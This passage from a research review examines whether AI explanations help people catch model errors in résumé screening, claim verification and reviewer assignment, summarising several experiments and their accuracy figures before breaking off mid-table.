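The heatmaps shaded words in the résumé, with darker colours for words that supposedly had more influence on AI-Hire's advice. Cecil and colleagues hoped people would see which phrases had led to the advice and judge whether those phrases justified it. Some participants found the heatmaps overwhelming and many felt rushed, so the next experiment had no time limit.

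The last experiment replaced the heatmaps with a simpler display of one bar per criterion, showing how fully the applicant met it. A bar was green at 100% and red below that, and an applicant was suitable only if every bar was green. Five green bars next to the verdict "unsuitable", for example, would reveal a mistake.

The paper's regression results can be converted into estimates of a typical participant's accuracy, which differ slightly from the plain averages above.

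| | Right advice, unexplained | Right advice, explained | Wrong advice, unexplained | Wrong advice, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, 60 seconds | 81% | 80% | 59% | 65% |
| Heatmaps, no time limit | 77% | 80% | 67% | 60% |
| Charts | 78% | 80% | 64% | 65% |

When the advice was wrong, none of the differences in accuracy between explained and unexplained advice was statistically significant. With heatmaps, accuracy on wrong advice went up in one experiment and down in the other, as chance would tend to produce. The estimates are also imprecise. For the charts, the margin of error runs from about 6 points worse to about 8 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible.

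In the 60-second experiment, heatmaps accounted for little of the improvement over the control group. The two groups with advice differed by only 0.7 points, even though people with heatmaps did significantly better than the control group and people with unexplained advice did not.

The charts had a clearer effect on ratings. People rated correct advice more highly when it came with a chart. When the advice was wrong, the chart raised their confidence in their own decisions by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the charts made errors easier to spot, so people felt surer about overruling the advice. But accuracy on the résumés with wrong advice hardly changed. The heatmaps raised ratings of the advice by half a point when there was no time limit, but this effect was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between participants, such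 as their attitudes to AI.

The charts did surprisingly little, given that they dealt with one criterion at a time, like the highlights that raised accuracy on the news articles. A likely reason is that a bar shows how an applicant rates on a criterion but not where the evidence is. To check a red bar for work experience, a person still has to find the relevant lines in a two-page résumé. Participants also knew that their mistakes would harm nobody, so they may have checked less carefully than a real recruiter would.

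### Did experience help?

Human-resources staff and students were both 68.2% accurate without advice, and wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points among staff and 11 among students. The students did slightly better with advice from a colleague than from AI-Hire, though the difference disappeared after adjustment. The staff showed no such difference.

The staff were fairly junior, averaging 27 years old with about three years of experience, and only about half worked in recruitment. They took part only in an experiment without explanations. Cecil and colleagues then switched to students because the two groups had behaved so similarly. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether professionals would use the heatmaps or charts better than students.

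In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people, 88 of whom had experience selecting applicants, to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw scores said to come from an algorithm, which were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as English skills and final grade, had affected each score.

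When the scores were wrong, the bars were too negative as well. One chart showed an applicant's English as a weakness although the résumé described them as fluent. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to notice such contradictions and move further away. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate, and recruiting experience didn't change these results. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but the charts clearly failed to expose the errors, even though they made people feel that they understood the algorithm better.

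### When the recruiter knows something the model doesn't

A recruiter who has met an applicant may have information that the model lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such information after reading a model's reasoning. After studying ten past decisions, 752 participants saw simplified résumés with ratings from 1 to 5 and predicted whether each applicant would be hired. For the first 20 applicants, they saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which they knew the model did not have.

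Participants made an initial decision, saw a large language model's recommendation, and then made a final decision. One group saw none of the model's reasoning, one saw a short version of it, and one saw a long version.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, without personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, with personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
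| Gain in accuracy from personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Everyone benefited from the extra rating, but people who read the model's reasoning benefited less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people trust the model too much. Readers of the reasoning also agreed with the model more often, which fits this conclusion, but the gain in accuracy is an imperfect measure of the harm. Reading the reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 applicants, when they and the model had the same information, so their gain could be smaller partly because they started out more accurate.

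*Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024), a smaller study of ten job seekers, ten company representatives and ten recruiters, compared real explanations with random ones. The recruiters chose the best of five candidates for a vacancy, once with explanations based on what the model had given weight to and once with those weights randomised. They scored 1.4 out of 3 for correctness and took 282 seconds with the real explanations, compared with 1.8 and 299 seconds with the random ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

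The study had little chance of finding a difference, because participants saw the same five options both times and only 7 of the 30 changed their answer. Their comments showed that many believed similar work experience was the model's main argument even when the random explanation gave it little weight, so they were apparently reading their own reasons into the explanation. Several asked for explanations that quoted the vacancy and the résumé, such as a requirement for two years of experience next to the job that meets it. That would be a form of task-specific highlighting, which none of these hiring experiments tested.

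### What recruiters say they lack

In *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 recruiters and human-resources professionals about their software. When the software's ranking differed from their own view, the recruiters mostly complained that they couldn't correct it. After one recruiter marked several Google employees as good matches, the software suggested only Google employees, and the recruiter had no precise way to undo this.

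Another recruiter searched for people with Python experience. The top match had used Python but had never focused on web development in it. An explanation of the score would have added little, since the recruiter could see the problem from the résumé. The recruiter wanted the software to account for how people had used a skill, and also wanted to refine the search by hand, but some websites were removing the manual options. Li and colleagues recommend keeping these options and showing manual results alongside the software's ranking so that recruiters can compare the two.

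These interviews record what recruiters said they needed. Nobody measured whether recruiters with more control hired better people, and a recruiter who trusts their own judgement over the software's may be wrong. Some recruiters, including a newcomer to the job, liked the software because it found candidates faster. More recently, recruiters told Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) that generative AI had made them only marginally more efficient and that they had lost some of their skills by using it.

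Recruiters may also want explanations for reasons other than accuracy. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), recruiters preferred longer written explanations because these gave them more arguments for convincing the employer and the applicant of a match. An explanation that serves this purpose well could still make a bad match harder to notice.

### Who is the right person for the job?

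The correct match for a news summary is the article it was written from. Choosing which applicant to hire has no correct answer of this kind, so each experiment had to define its own.

| Experiment | Ground truth |
|---|---|
| Cecil and colleagues | Whether the applicant meets the listed criteria |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Suitability ratings from six graduate students |
| Chen and colleagues | A formula that combines the three ratings |
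| Schellingerhout and colleagues | The candidate who had got furthest with the employer in a job site's records |

The strict criteria in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues make errors easy to count, but they also count some good choices as mistakes. The recruiter who searched for Python developers told Li and colleagues about hiring people who met only 75% to 80% of the requirements and then thrived. Real criteria also change during a search. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a workshop with 30 recruiters, human-resources professionals and policy makers, where participants said that recruiters often go back to the employer to amend the requirements and refine them further as they talk to candidates.

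Ratings and past matches capture more of this judgement but include its errors. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that when recruiters' choices are treated as the correct answers, a participant who disagrees with them may have made the better choice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters and the language model GPT-4 showed limited agreement in rating real résumés, but this doesn't show who was wrong. The review suggests that software should sometimes report a tie or ask for more information instead of ranking applicants when the evidence doesn't show which of them is better.

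Some researchers study bias instead, so they don't need a correct answer. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) gave people advice that favoured men or women. People's later unaided choices followed the bias if the advice had no explanations, but went against it if the advice was explained.

Employers can also judge screening decisions by how applicants do later. *Better Together* (2025) measured the share of shortlisted candidates who passed the final interview. It was about 20 percentage points higher when shortlists used information from AI-led interviews than when they were based on résumés. But interviewers can be wrong, and they never meet the applicants rejected in screening, so this measure would miss the error if an explanation persuaded a recruiter to turn down a suitable applicant. Experiments with invented résumés can count such errors because the researchers know which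 rejected applicants were suitable.

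## Checking claims with written explanations from language models

Checking a claim against a source is a matching task in which a person decides whether a passage (the candidate document) supports the claim (the query document). A passage usually either supports a claim or doesn't, so experimenters can count mistakes with more confidence than in hiring, where two recruiters can reasonably disagree about an applicant. Language models can now read the passages, give a verdict and write a paragraph of reasons. The paragraph reads like an account of how the model decided, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate.

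*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of such explanations. People who read them were much faster than people who read the passages, and about equally accurate overall, but they accepted most of the model's mistakes. The model was GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT used in mid-2023 and which is far weaker than current models. It judged 78% of the claims correctly, so a current model would produce fewer wrong explanations.

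### Passages, explanations and arguments for each side

The experiment used 200 claims about facts in Wikipedia, half of them true. The people who wrote the claims were trying to fool others, and each claim took at least two different Wikipedia sentences to settle. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each without a time limit. The groups saw:

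- the claim alone
- the claim and the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that search software rated most relevant
- the claim and ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, which the model wrote after reading the same ten paragraphs
- the claim, the paragraphs and the explanation
- the claim and two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that it was true and one that it was false

The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's single verdict was right, including for the groups that never saw that verdict.

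| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for each side | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was 74% with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with the claim alone. When the explanation was wrong, its readers were less accurate than people who saw only the claim, and less accurate than chance. Readers of the explanation took about 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for people with passages and 2.7 for people with both. Si and colleagues found that these readers spent about as long on claims where the explanation was wrong as on claims where it was right, so the errors apparently did not make them think more carefully.

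Each person saw only four or five wrong explanations, so every figure in the last column comes from about 70 decisions. That is too few to tell whether adding passages to the explanation helped people catch errors (43% against 35%). The improvement from arguments for each side (56% against 35%) was statistically significant, but those arguments lowered accuracy by 14 points when the single explanation would have been right.

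No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without the explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. People might have followed a bare "true" or "false" just as readily.

### How people caught wrong explanations

Participants also wrote down the reasons for their decisions. When readers of the explanation overruled a wrong verdict, their most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one true claim, worded oddly on purpose, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT's verdict was "false", but its explanation placed his death in Massachusetts and his burial in the Bronx, so a reader could spot the mistake without knowing anything about Hughes.

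A wrong explanation that is consistent offers no such clue. Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT repeated that he ranks third when arguing for the claim, and gave his correct rank, fifth, when arguing against it. Someone with only the two arguments cannot tell which rank is wrong. In the group that saw both sides, 42% of the written reasons were about which argument was stronger or more convincing, but a well-written argument can be convincing even when it is false. Another 27% noted that the two sides agreed, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it was given, which revealed the answer.

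The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. When some was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people with passages also did worse. An explanation based on the same search results is therefore a poor way to check the passages, because it tends to fail on the same claims.

The paragraphs averaged 188 words, so ten of them would take more than seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute. People spent a third of that time, skimming with the help of highlighted keywords. They were still misled less by the model's errors than people who read the explanation.

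### Newer experiments on checking AI answers

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a similar comparison with 162 people and a newer model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. All the model's real answers were correct, so Irons and colleagues had it invent plausible errors for about 30% of the details. One group could open the full article, one saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked as the best matches for the answer, and one saw a written explanation.

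| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but readers of explanations were significantly worse at recognising wrong answers. The problem was mainly with lists and summaries. For short answers such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups.

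The explanations in this experiment were unusually likely to mislead. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes wrote that an answer was wrong despite this instruction, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model instructed to look for mistakes would probably have misled fewer people. Participants who read the explanations could not open the article, so they could not check anything they doubted.

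In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to assess eight claims each from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group got no explanation, a second read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the model's level of certainty. Participants then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

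| | No written reasons | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Written reasons led people to read less of the evidence but did not significantly change how often they used wrong verdicts. Everyone saw the verdict, so this comparison isolates the effect of the written reasons, which the experiment by Si and colleagues could not do. The result is encouraging, but participants could easily be cautious by choosing to do more research, while an editor with a deadline has to decide. Warren and colleagues also did not measure how well people could tell true claims from false ones.

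### Linking the answer to facts in the question

An explanation should be easier to check if it shows which part of the source each statement relies on. The coloured links that Nguyen and colleagues tested on students come from a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model receives eight worked examples, then repeats the question with tags around the key facts. It then writes its answer, adding matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts, and software turns the tags into colours. The method also makes models more accurate, by two to three points on average in most kinds of test.

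For the test on people, Nguyen and colleagues copied 120 tagged answers and deleted the tags from the copies. Both groups judged the same wording, which suggests that the colours were the reason students who saw them accepted more wrong answers.

For example, a passage about an American football game mentions three field goals that one player kicked in the fourth quarter, from 46, 19 and 37 yards. Asked how many he kicked, the model left the 37-yard kick unmarked and wrongly answered two. A student who followed the colours would find each statement in the answer supported by the passage and could easily overlook the unmarked kick. SHAP and BERTSum had the same fault in the Calbuco question.

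In other wrong answers, the model marked the right facts but used them incorrectly. For instance, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Links to the question cannot reveal an arithmetic error, and the students were not supposed to use scratch paper.

The scoring may have exaggerated the effect. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded that the student had judged the answer wrong, so a timeout counted as a success when the model was wrong and as a mistake when it was right. Students without colours were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would widen the gap between the groups in both columns.

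### Longer and more persuasive explanations

Explanations that change more decisions are useful only if most of the changes are improvements. Wang and colleagues asked people to classify short news extracts as left, centre or right. Participants who read detailed explanations from GPT-4o changed 19.89% of their decisions, compared with 7.53% for those who read one-sentence explanations, but most of the changes were not improvements. The table compares the changes with the label assigned to the article's publisher.

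| | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 14 of 186 | 37 of 186 |
| Changed to the publisher's label | 5 | 14 |
| Changed away from the publisher's label | 5 | 14 |
| Changed from one other label to another | 4 | 9 |

With both lengths, equal numbers of changes went towards and away from the publisher's label. In 42 of the 51 changes, people switched to the model's label, and the model matched the publisher only about half the time. More persuasive explanations therefore produced more changes in both directions.

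The publisher's label is only a rough standard. Two trained researchers independently labelled the 60 articles and agreed with it 90% and 82% of the time, so some of the changes away from it may have been sensible. The two versions of the explanation came with different labels for eight articles, but the detailed version still changed more decisions when Wang and colleagues excluded those articles.

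In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 participants a table of facts about a person and asked them to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

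None of the explanation styles significantly changed accuracy. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further, but it made people slower to decide, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the model when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% for the two persuasive styles, but this difference could be due to chance.

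The participants had no document that could settle whether a student passed, so this was not a matching task, and an explanation could only make a prediction seem more or less plausible. Explanations may work much better when people can test the reasoning themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* provides an example with logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In the 2026 study, people were 72.5% accurate with a language model's explanations and 48.5% accurate with its predictions alone. The model alone was 60% accurate.

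These explanations helped people both when the model was right and when it was wrong. People agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were the highest for any kind of help in the experiment, though the second was still below half. The results fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check, since an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it.

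### How accurate the model has to be

Whether an explanation raises accuracy overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose, with invented rates, that an explanation adds 5 percentage points to people's accuracy when the model is right and costs 20 points when it is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, the average change is

5p − 20(1 − p) = 25p − 20

This is zero when p is 0.8, so the explanation has no net effect when the model is 80% accurate. The next table applies the same invented rates to 1,000 decisions.

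| Model accuracy | Correct decisions gained where the model is right | Correct decisions lost where the model is wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 80 | −50 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 45 | 20 | +25 |
| 98% | 49 | 4 | +45 |

A stronger model improves people's average accuracy because it is wrong less often. When it is wrong, its explanation still lowers their accuracy by 20 points. A study that reports only overall accuracy could therefore show explanations changing from harmful to helpful even if people were no better at catching errors.

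For any gain g and cost c, the break-even accuracy is c / (g + c). The experiments on claims and answers give these estimates:

| Comparison | Gain when the model is right | Cost when the model is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: explanation instead of the claim alone | 26 points | 14 points | 35% |
| Si and colleagues: explanation instead of passages | 8 points | 19 points | 70% |
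| Irons and colleagues: explanation instead of three paragraphs | 14 points | 40 points | 74% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: coloured links instead of plain text | 5.7 points | 17.4 points | 75% |
| Irons and colleagues: explanation instead of the full article | 7 points | 33 points | 82% |

How much a model's written explanation helps people check a claim depends heavily on what they would otherwise have. Even a poor model's explanation can help more than having nothing to read, but explanations have to be right much more often to help more than the source.

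Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to estimate how their coloured links would affect people's accuracy on 17 sets of questions. Estimated accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average, but fell by about 2 points on a set about spatial relationships, where the models were right only 59% to 72% of the time.

The relevant measure is the model's accuracy on the decisions people bring to it. A model might be 95% accurate on claims in general but much less accurate on those hard enough that people check them with the model.

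The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. If accepting a false claim is five times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the loss in the invented example becomes 100 points and the break-even accuracy rises to about 95%.

The harm per error may rise or fall as models improve. Stronger models probably contradict themselves less, and contradictions were the clue people used most often to catch GPT-3.5's mistakes. People may also check less carefully once mistakes become rare. On the other hand, a stronger model might be better at pointing out where its answer is uncertain.

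Some indirect evidence suggests that better models do not make false arguments less convincing. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. Across several leading models, true arguments were not consistently more persuasive than false ones, although later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. This evidence is indirect because the models that made false arguments were instructed to do so, whereas a fact-checking model would make them by mistake.

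*Justified or Just Convincing?* argues that research on overreliance has lacked a formal measure of whether explanations help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. This 2026 paper also cites studies in which methods for reducing overreliance did not make people better at deciding when to rely on a model. Reporting people's accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers at least shows this problem.

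With a better model, the two measures can favor different groups, as the figures from Irons and colleagues illustrate. Suppose 95% of the model's answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Readers of explanations would then be about 95% accurate overall, compared with 90% for people with the full article, who would reject more right answers. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also be 95% accurate. Of every 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong, and people with the article would catch about 37 of those, compared with about 20 for readers of explanations.

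## Assigning reviewers to papers

An editor choosing a reviewer has to judge someone's expertise from a whole list of publications, whereas a person checking a claim can often settle it with one passage. The editor also usually doesn't learn whether another reviewer would have been better. Kim and colleagues wanted their news-article task to imitate the choice of a reviewer.

A meta-reviewer oversees a paper's review. At *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the action editor fills this role and picks three reviewers from the ranked list. Some conferences instead let software assign reviewers and ask area chairs, senior researchers who each handle a batch of papers, to change the assignments where necessary. OpenReview supports both arrangements. Its guides, *Paper Matching and Assignment*, explain automatic and manual assignment and how organisers can let area chairs replace reviewers.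 Organisers can also use subject areas and reviewers' bids for papers they would like to review when assigning papers.

### From a list of papers to an assignment

Scoring software usually compares the title and abstract of the submission with those of each paper in a reviewer's profile. It then combines the similarities into one affinity score, for example by taking the highest or the average. In *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a single unusual paper can distort this score. Their example is a specialist in retrieval-augmented generation (language models that look up documents before answering) who once co-authored a paper on graph learning.

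Suppose a submission is about graph learning, and each of two reviewers has four papers. The similarities are invented.

| Reviewer | Similarity of each paper to the submission | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval specialist | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Graph specialist | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Ranking reviewers by their highest similarity score puts the wrong person first. Ranking them by their average works here, but it would penalise a graph specialist who also publishes on many other subjects. An editor who saw the titles behind the 0.9 score could spot the problem quickly if the display also showed how little else the reviewer had written on graphs.

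When software makes the assignments, the scores are only part of the reason for each one, because reviewers can take a limited number of papers. Suppose two reviewers can take one paper each, with these scores:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Paper 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Reviewer A is the better match for both papers. Software that maximises the total score gives paper 1 to A and paper 2 to B, for a total of 1.2 rather than 1.1. PeerReview4All, a method that some computer science conferences have used, maximises the lowest score that any paper receives. It gives paper 1 to B and paper 2 to A, so that no paper has a match below 0.5. The area chair for paper 1 might reasonably wonder why A is missing. The method assigned A to paper 2 because B is a worse match for that paper than for paper 1, and explaining B's affinity score for paper 1 would not show this.

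### What meta-reviewers say they want

In *What Factors Should Paper-Reviewer Assignments Rely On?*, Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers (2022) surveyed people involved in conferences on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Kim and colleagues report that 20% of the meta-reviewers in the survey found affinity scores of little or no use. Respondents ranked the scores below more concrete facts, such as whether a reviewer had worked on similar tasks or used the same datasets or similar methods. They also complained that they had to find these facts themselves by skimming publication lists.

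The facts they asked for are easy to check. If a display shows that a reviewer has used the same dataset as the submission, the editor can open the paper and confirm it. Each fact also concerns one part of the submission, like the highlights that raised accuracy on the news articles. But the survey measured only what people wanted, and nobody tested whether meta-reviewers who had these facts chose better reviewers.

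### How often the scores are wrong

To measure errors in the scores, researchers need to know who is qualified to review which papers. Stelmakh and colleagues asked 58 researchers to recall five to ten papers that they had read in the past year but not written, and to rate their own expertise in reviewing each one. They released the resulting 477 ratings as *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*. The scale ran from 1 to 5 in steps of a quarter point. A 1 meant that the person was not qualified to review the paper, a 3 that they could review it adequately although a substantial part was outside their expertise, and a 5 that they could evaluate every aspect.

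Stelmakh and colleagues then took pairs of papers rated by the same person and checked whether each scoring method gave the higher score to the paper with the higher rating. In the 261 easy pairs, the person rated one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2. In the 417 hard pairs, both ratings were at least 4 but differed. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

| Scoring method | Easy pairs in the right order | Hard pairs in the right order |
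|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts, titles and abstracts | 80% | 62% |
| Weighted word counts, full texts | 84% | 64% |
| ELMo (general-purpose embeddings) | 70% | 57% |
| ACL (embeddings trained on language research) | 78% | 62% |
| SPECTER (embeddings trained on citations) | 85% | 57% |
| SPECTER+MFR (several embeddings per paper) | 88% | 60% |

In 12% of easy pairs, even the best method ranked a paper the reviewer was barely qualified to judge above one they knew well. On hard pairs, the methods differ too little to show which is best, since each figure is uncertain by six to eight percentage points either way. The version published in 2025 adds SPECTER2, a newer model in the same family, which did best among methods that use only titles and abstracts. Weighted word counts did equally well with full texts.

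These error rates may be somewhat higher than in everyday use, because participants were asked to include papers that might trick the software. One suggested example was a paper on how information spreads through social networks, which software might wrongly match with an expert in information theory. About 40% of the participants were from Carnegie Mellon University.

Newer methods make fewer errors. *MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method put 81.6% of all pairs in the same dataset in the right order, compared with 80.1% for Liu and colleagues' method and 71.9% for weighted word counts. The paper does not report results for easy and hard pairs separately, so the improvement on hard pairs is unknown. The gap between the top two methods is also smaller than the difference that test setup can make. SPECTER2 got 78.6% of the pairs right when Liu and colleagues ran it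 and 75.6% when Yang and colleagues did.

Accuracy treats all errors alike, although confusing a 5 with a 1 is much worse than confusing a 5 with a 4.75. These studies therefore also report a loss that weights each error by the difference between the two ratings:

loss = (sum of rating differences over wrongly ordered pairs) / (sum of rating differences over all pairs)

Suppose a reviewer rates three papers 5, 4 and 1, and the software scores them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. Only the first two are in the wrong order. The rating differences for the three pairs are 1, 4 and 3, which add up to 8. The misordered pair has a difference of 1, so the loss is 1/8, or 0.125, although one pair in three is wrong. Yang and colleagues reduced the loss on the gold-standard data to 0.18, from 0.28 for weighted word counts.

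The two measures can give sharply different results for large language models. Yang and colleagues asked two general-purpose models from 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, to score each match directly. On a newer set of ratings, the models had a lower loss than weighted word counts when comparing reviewers for a paper, but put only about half of the pairs in the right order. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models could recognise clearly unsuitable reviewers but struggled with close comparisons. Tied scores may also explain the difference. In the version of the loss they used, a tie adds nothing, whereas their accuracy measure counts only correct orderings. A model that gave many reviewers the same round number would do well on the loss and poorly on accuracy. A tie is less harmful to an editor than a wrong ranking, but the editor must still choose between the tied reviewers.

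### Comparing two reviewers for one paper

The gold-standard pairs compare two papers for one reviewer, but an editor has to compare reviewers for one paper, which requires ratings from different people. Liu and colleagues collected such ratings for LR-Bench, the newer set, by emailing researchers and asking them to rate their familiarity with up to six recent papers after reading the titles and abstracts. They described each of the scale's five levels in detail to encourage people to use it in the same way. They received 1,055 usable ratings, but few papers had ratings from more than one person, so only 214 pairs compare two reviewers for the same paper.

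The methods of Liu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues both put the more expert reviewer first in 75% of the test pairs of this kind. Some of the errors may come from the reviewers' ratings of their own expertise, because a modest expert can rate themselves lower than an overconfident beginner.

The software that Yang and colleagues built also writes an assessment of each reviewer. It lists the kinds of expertise that a paper requires, cites the reviewer's publications as evidence for each, and decides whether the reviewer is suitable. This is close to the structured information that meta-reviewers asked for. The assessment also distinguishes central expertise from incidental overlap. If a paper proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on standard benchmarks, an expert on the benchmarks and an expert on such algorithms might have equal affinity scores, but the algorithm expert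 is better placed to judge the main contribution.

Yang and colleagues tested these decisions on 610 pairs of reviewers and papers from LR-Bench, counting a reviewer as suitable if they rated themselves 4 or 5. The last column is derived from the other published figures.

| | Decisions that were right | Suitable reviewers accepted | Unsuitable reviewers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, asked directly | 59% | 96% | 67% |
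| Qwen3.5-Plus, asked to list expertise and evidence first | 68% | 85% | 45% |
| The model that Yang and colleagues trained | 72% | 82% | 36% |

Listing the evidence first made the general-purpose model more critical, and training a much smaller model for the task helped further. But the trained model still approved more than a third of the unsuitable reviewers, giving reasons and citations each time. In the experiments on checking claims, people often accepted wrong answers that came with a plausible explanation. An editor could check the cited publications, so the risk may be smaller here, but Yang and colleagues did not test the assessments on editors.

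### Showing the closest papers

Kim and colleagues adapted their Semantic highlighting, which finds passages similar in meaning to each part of the query, into a tool for meta-reviewers called R2P2. The user enters the submission's title and abstract and a link to a reviewer's profile. R2P2 then works in three steps:

1. It ranks the reviewer's papers by how similar their abstracts are to the submission's, using SPECTER2.
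2. It shows the most similar pairs of sentences side by side, one from the submission's abstract and one from the abstract of a top-ranked paper.
3. If that isn't enough, the user can select one of the reviewer's papers and a sentence from the submission, and see the most relevant sentences in that paper's abstract.

The colours used for the news articles would have been impractical here, because a reviewer's profile contains far more text than three articles. Showing a little at first and more on request keeps the display readable.

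A few colleagues of the researchers tried R2P2 by rating five assignments from the gold-standard dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. Their feedback was generally positive. They found the titles of the most relevant papers particularly useful, and often used them to work out how the reviewer's research related to the submission. They also said someone skimming a full publication list could easily miss a few important papers.

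The sentence pairs worked less well. R2P2 sometimes matched the opening sentences of two abstracts, which described the general field and gave little information about the specific match. This is a predictable weakness of choosing sentences by similarity, since two papers on galaxies are likely to begin similarly whether or not both are about polarised light. One colleague suggested using the typical structure of an abstract to choose more varied sentences, because specific details tend to come near the end.

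R2P2 could also make a reviewer look more expert than they are. It searches for the reviewer's papers closest to the submission, so the retrieval specialist's one paper on graphs would appear at the top. Showing how many of the reviewer's recent papers are on the subject, and whether the reviewer was the lead author, would help an editor judge whether the match is typical of their work.

This feedback is useful for improving the design, but it is not evidence that R2P2 improves decisions. Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figures and had no comparison group. They describe a larger controlled study with experts as a next step.

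### Assignments by staff and by software

*Who Is a Better Matchmaker?* (Xi, Pi and colleagues, 2026) tested assignments more rigorously, but did not test explanations. Staff and software independently assigned judges to the same ventures in a Harvard University startup competition that awards more than $500,000 a year. The software combined weighted word counts with embeddings to compare each judge's profile with each venture's application, then used PeerReview4All to make the assignments.

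The comparison covered the smallest of the competition's three tracks, which had 19 ventures and 66 judges. The judges did not know who or what had assigned them. Fifty-nine of them rated a total of 309 matches, from 1 to 5, on how well the venture matched their background and expertise.

| | Number of ratings | Average rating |
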